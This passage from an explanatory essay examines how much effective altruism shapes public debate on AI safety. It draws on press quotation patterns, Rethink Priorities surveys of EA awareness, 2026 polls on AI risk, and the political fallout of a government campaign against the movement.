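Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, found EA's interest in AI "a little bit off-putting" at first but later decided he was wrong. He now thinks nobody would take AI safety very seriously without the movement's pioneers. His view is close to the memo's claim about a pipeline, except that he is grateful for it. Both probably give EA too much credit, since Russell was asking in 1995 what would happen if AI succeeded.

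Olvera objects to the gloomy image and suspects that many in the loud, pessimistic minority overstate their certainty because they want others to act. Olvera would rather people knew about GiveWell, which estimates that its recommended charities have saved about 340,000 lives. Olvera says that much of the movement has stayed silent during the attacks, and that many people in AI safety would prefer not to use the movement's label.

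EA has no leader who could correct the record for everyone. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, considers this a good thing even though "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Reporters therefore have to choose who represents EA, and they can easily miss its quieter members.

Anthropic's staff have instead distanced the company from EA, despite its older ties to the movement. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles for its Claude models, has said that EA is "not a theme of the organization".

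### Who gets quoted

NPR's guide, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), describes a range of competing voices and ideologies instead of two opposing sides. The picture above it shows Gebru, Amodei, Sacks, Bannon, Hinton and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist. None is known to identify as an effective altruist. Amodei and Hinton share the movement's concern about catastrophe, while Gebru and Sacks are among its best-known critics. An editor presumably chose these faces for variety, so the picture isn't evidence of whom the press usually quotes, but it does show that several prominent people in the debate come from outside EA.

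In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen points out that Bannon and the left-wing senator Elizabeth Warren ended up supporting the same AI bill. Justen wrote the guide as a talk for new AI journalists and discloses that his employer, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, gets money from Coefficient Giving.

EA-linked donors could influence news coverage through this funding, so readers have reason to want it disclosed. The funding doesn't show that the journalists' articles are biased. To test for bias, researchers could compare these journalists' articles on particular events with those by other reporters at the same outlets, without knowing who wrote which.

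A good measure of EA's public voice would start with a random sample of articles about AI risk. Researchers would list everyone quoted and check separately whether each person identifies with EA, has EA funding or shares its beliefs. They would also record whether the person was defending or attacking the movement. Counting articles that mention "effective altruism" would be misleading, because it would treat the Department of War's posts, and every report about them, as evidence of the movement's prominence, even though the posts came from its opponents.

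Even a perfect count of press quotations couldn't show who does the research. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and reporters quote them 100 times in a month. If five effective altruists supply 60 of those quotations, they have most of the public voice but make up 0.5% of the field. Reporters tend to return to people who answer quickly and speak vividly. Researchers who study computer chips or dull software failures may never hear from a reporter.

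### How many people have heard of EA

Asking people whether they know about EA gives unreliable answers. YouGov reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with it. In *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, Rethink Priorities called this very unlikely. Its own survey of 6,130 people had found that 19% claimed to have heard of EA but only 2.6% passed the strictest checks, and Rethink Priorities suspected that even 2.6% was too high.

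Rethink Priorities repeated the exercise with about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. Respondents picked the terms they recognised from a list. Those who claimed to understand effective altruism had to explain it in their own words, and the researchers rejected definitions copied from the internet. An estimated 12% would claim to have heard of EA, but only 1–2% could give even a loose account of it. The list also included an invented term, "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which 8% said they knew, compared with 5% for longtermism.

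The movement's institutions and thinkers were just as little known. Only 4% of respondents had heard of Open Philanthropy, and MacAskill and Bostrom were recognized about as often as a made-up person. By contrast, 20% had heard of Bankman-Fried and 62% of OpenAI.

These results are weak evidence of whether people connect EA with AI safety. The researchers were looking for explanations about doing the most good, so a respondent who knew only that effective altruists fear AI might not have passed. But so few people could explain the movement at all that detailed beliefs about its role in AI research must have been very rare.

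Among people who knew EA, 65–70% viewed it favourably and 20–28% unfavourably. These percentages are imprecise because only 1–2% of the sample, about 56 to 112 people, knew EA. Those who had heard of FTX liked EA less. When Rethink Priorities gave everyone else a short description of EA, 57% responded positively and 7% negatively. The description began with finding effective charities and mentioned AI only at the end, so one focused on AI might have produced a different result.

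The survey took place well over a year before the September campaign. More people have surely heard of EA since then, and some will have first heard of it from a government department that was attacking it.

### How many people worry about AI

Concern about AI is far more common than knowledge of EA. Forlini reports a Politico poll on the risk to humanity, and *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) reports a similar result from Quinnipiac University. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) covers the pace of development.

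| Survey of US adults | When | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | Early 2025 | Knowledge of EA | 12% claim it, 1–2% can roughly explain it |
| Politico | Reported September 2026 | AI destroying humanity | 63% see at least a moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Future AI threatening human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |
| AP-NORC | October 2026 | Speed of AI development | 64% say too fast, 8% too slow |

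People who could explain EA in 2025 make up at most two percentage points of the 63% who told Politico that they saw a risk. Even if the September publicity raised knowledge of EA tenfold, to 20%, at least 43 points would still come from people who couldn't explain it. The movement's members can therefore make up only a tiny part of the worried public.

Effective altruists could still have influenced public opinion indirectly. Someone may have picked up the idea of human extinction from a news report about a letter that an EA-funded group organised, without learning who was behind it. Sacks's theory is roughly that this has happened on a huge scale. The polls can't rule that out, but they don't support it either, because people's views could also come from years of films about dangerous machines and months of news about AI agents breaking into computers.

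The concern also predates the events of September. In a 2024 survey, Rethink Priorities asked American adults about three perspectives on AI. They agreed most with the idea that AI could seriously endanger humanity and needed research, oversight, regulation or even a pause. Many also wanted more attention to ethical problems such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy, and respondents tended to reject developing AI as fast as possible. The most popular perspective combined several remedies, so both people who wanted only some extra oversight and people who wanted a complete stop could agree with it.

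The three 2026 polls also measured different things. People who think AI is developing too fast may fear unemployment more than extinction, and "a moderate risk" could mean 1% to one person and 30% to another. The UCL survey of AI researchers showed that people can believe AI poses some risk of catastrophe while worrying more about misinformation.

Forlini observes that opposition to AI seems to have grown since the administration began attacking EA. In the same weeks, Coxon resigned, the heads of several AI companies issued warnings, and there were reports of hacking. Any of these could have changed more minds than a post about effective altruism, so the timing doesn't show that the campaign backfired.

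### What the label can do

The EA label can affect AI safety even if it describes the field poorly. Researchers probably notice this first in recruitment. Someone hoping to work for a Republican senator now has a good reason to leave an EA student group off their CV, and a computer scientist with no interest in the movement may avoid AI safety because it sounds like a cult. If enough outsiders stay away, the field could become more like its caricature. The attention can also attract people. Robinson says that newcomers are curious about EA and that the movement is growing again after several difficult years.

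Funding is also at risk. Curi and Caputo reported that the attacks on Amodei could worry investors as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. The company's size gives it some protection. A small non-profit that depends on a government contract has much less. It might turn down an EA-linked grant to avoid trouble, or accept one and lose the contract.

The effect on policy may matter most. Some people told Forlini's publication that the attacks could break up the cross-party agreement beginning to form on AI rules. Calling Humans First "astroturf" lets an opponent dismiss its proposal for checking new models without discussing whether the checks would work. But AP-NORC found that majorities of both parties said AI was developing too fast, so by October the label had not made concern about AI a purely partisan issue.

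In the 2025 survey, 50% of Republicans responded positively to the short description of EA, compared with 67% of Democrats. A rule requiring safety tests might therefore lose Republican support if voters thought effective altruists had written it. Pollsters could test this by describing the same rule to two random groups and telling only one that an EA-linked organisation supports it.
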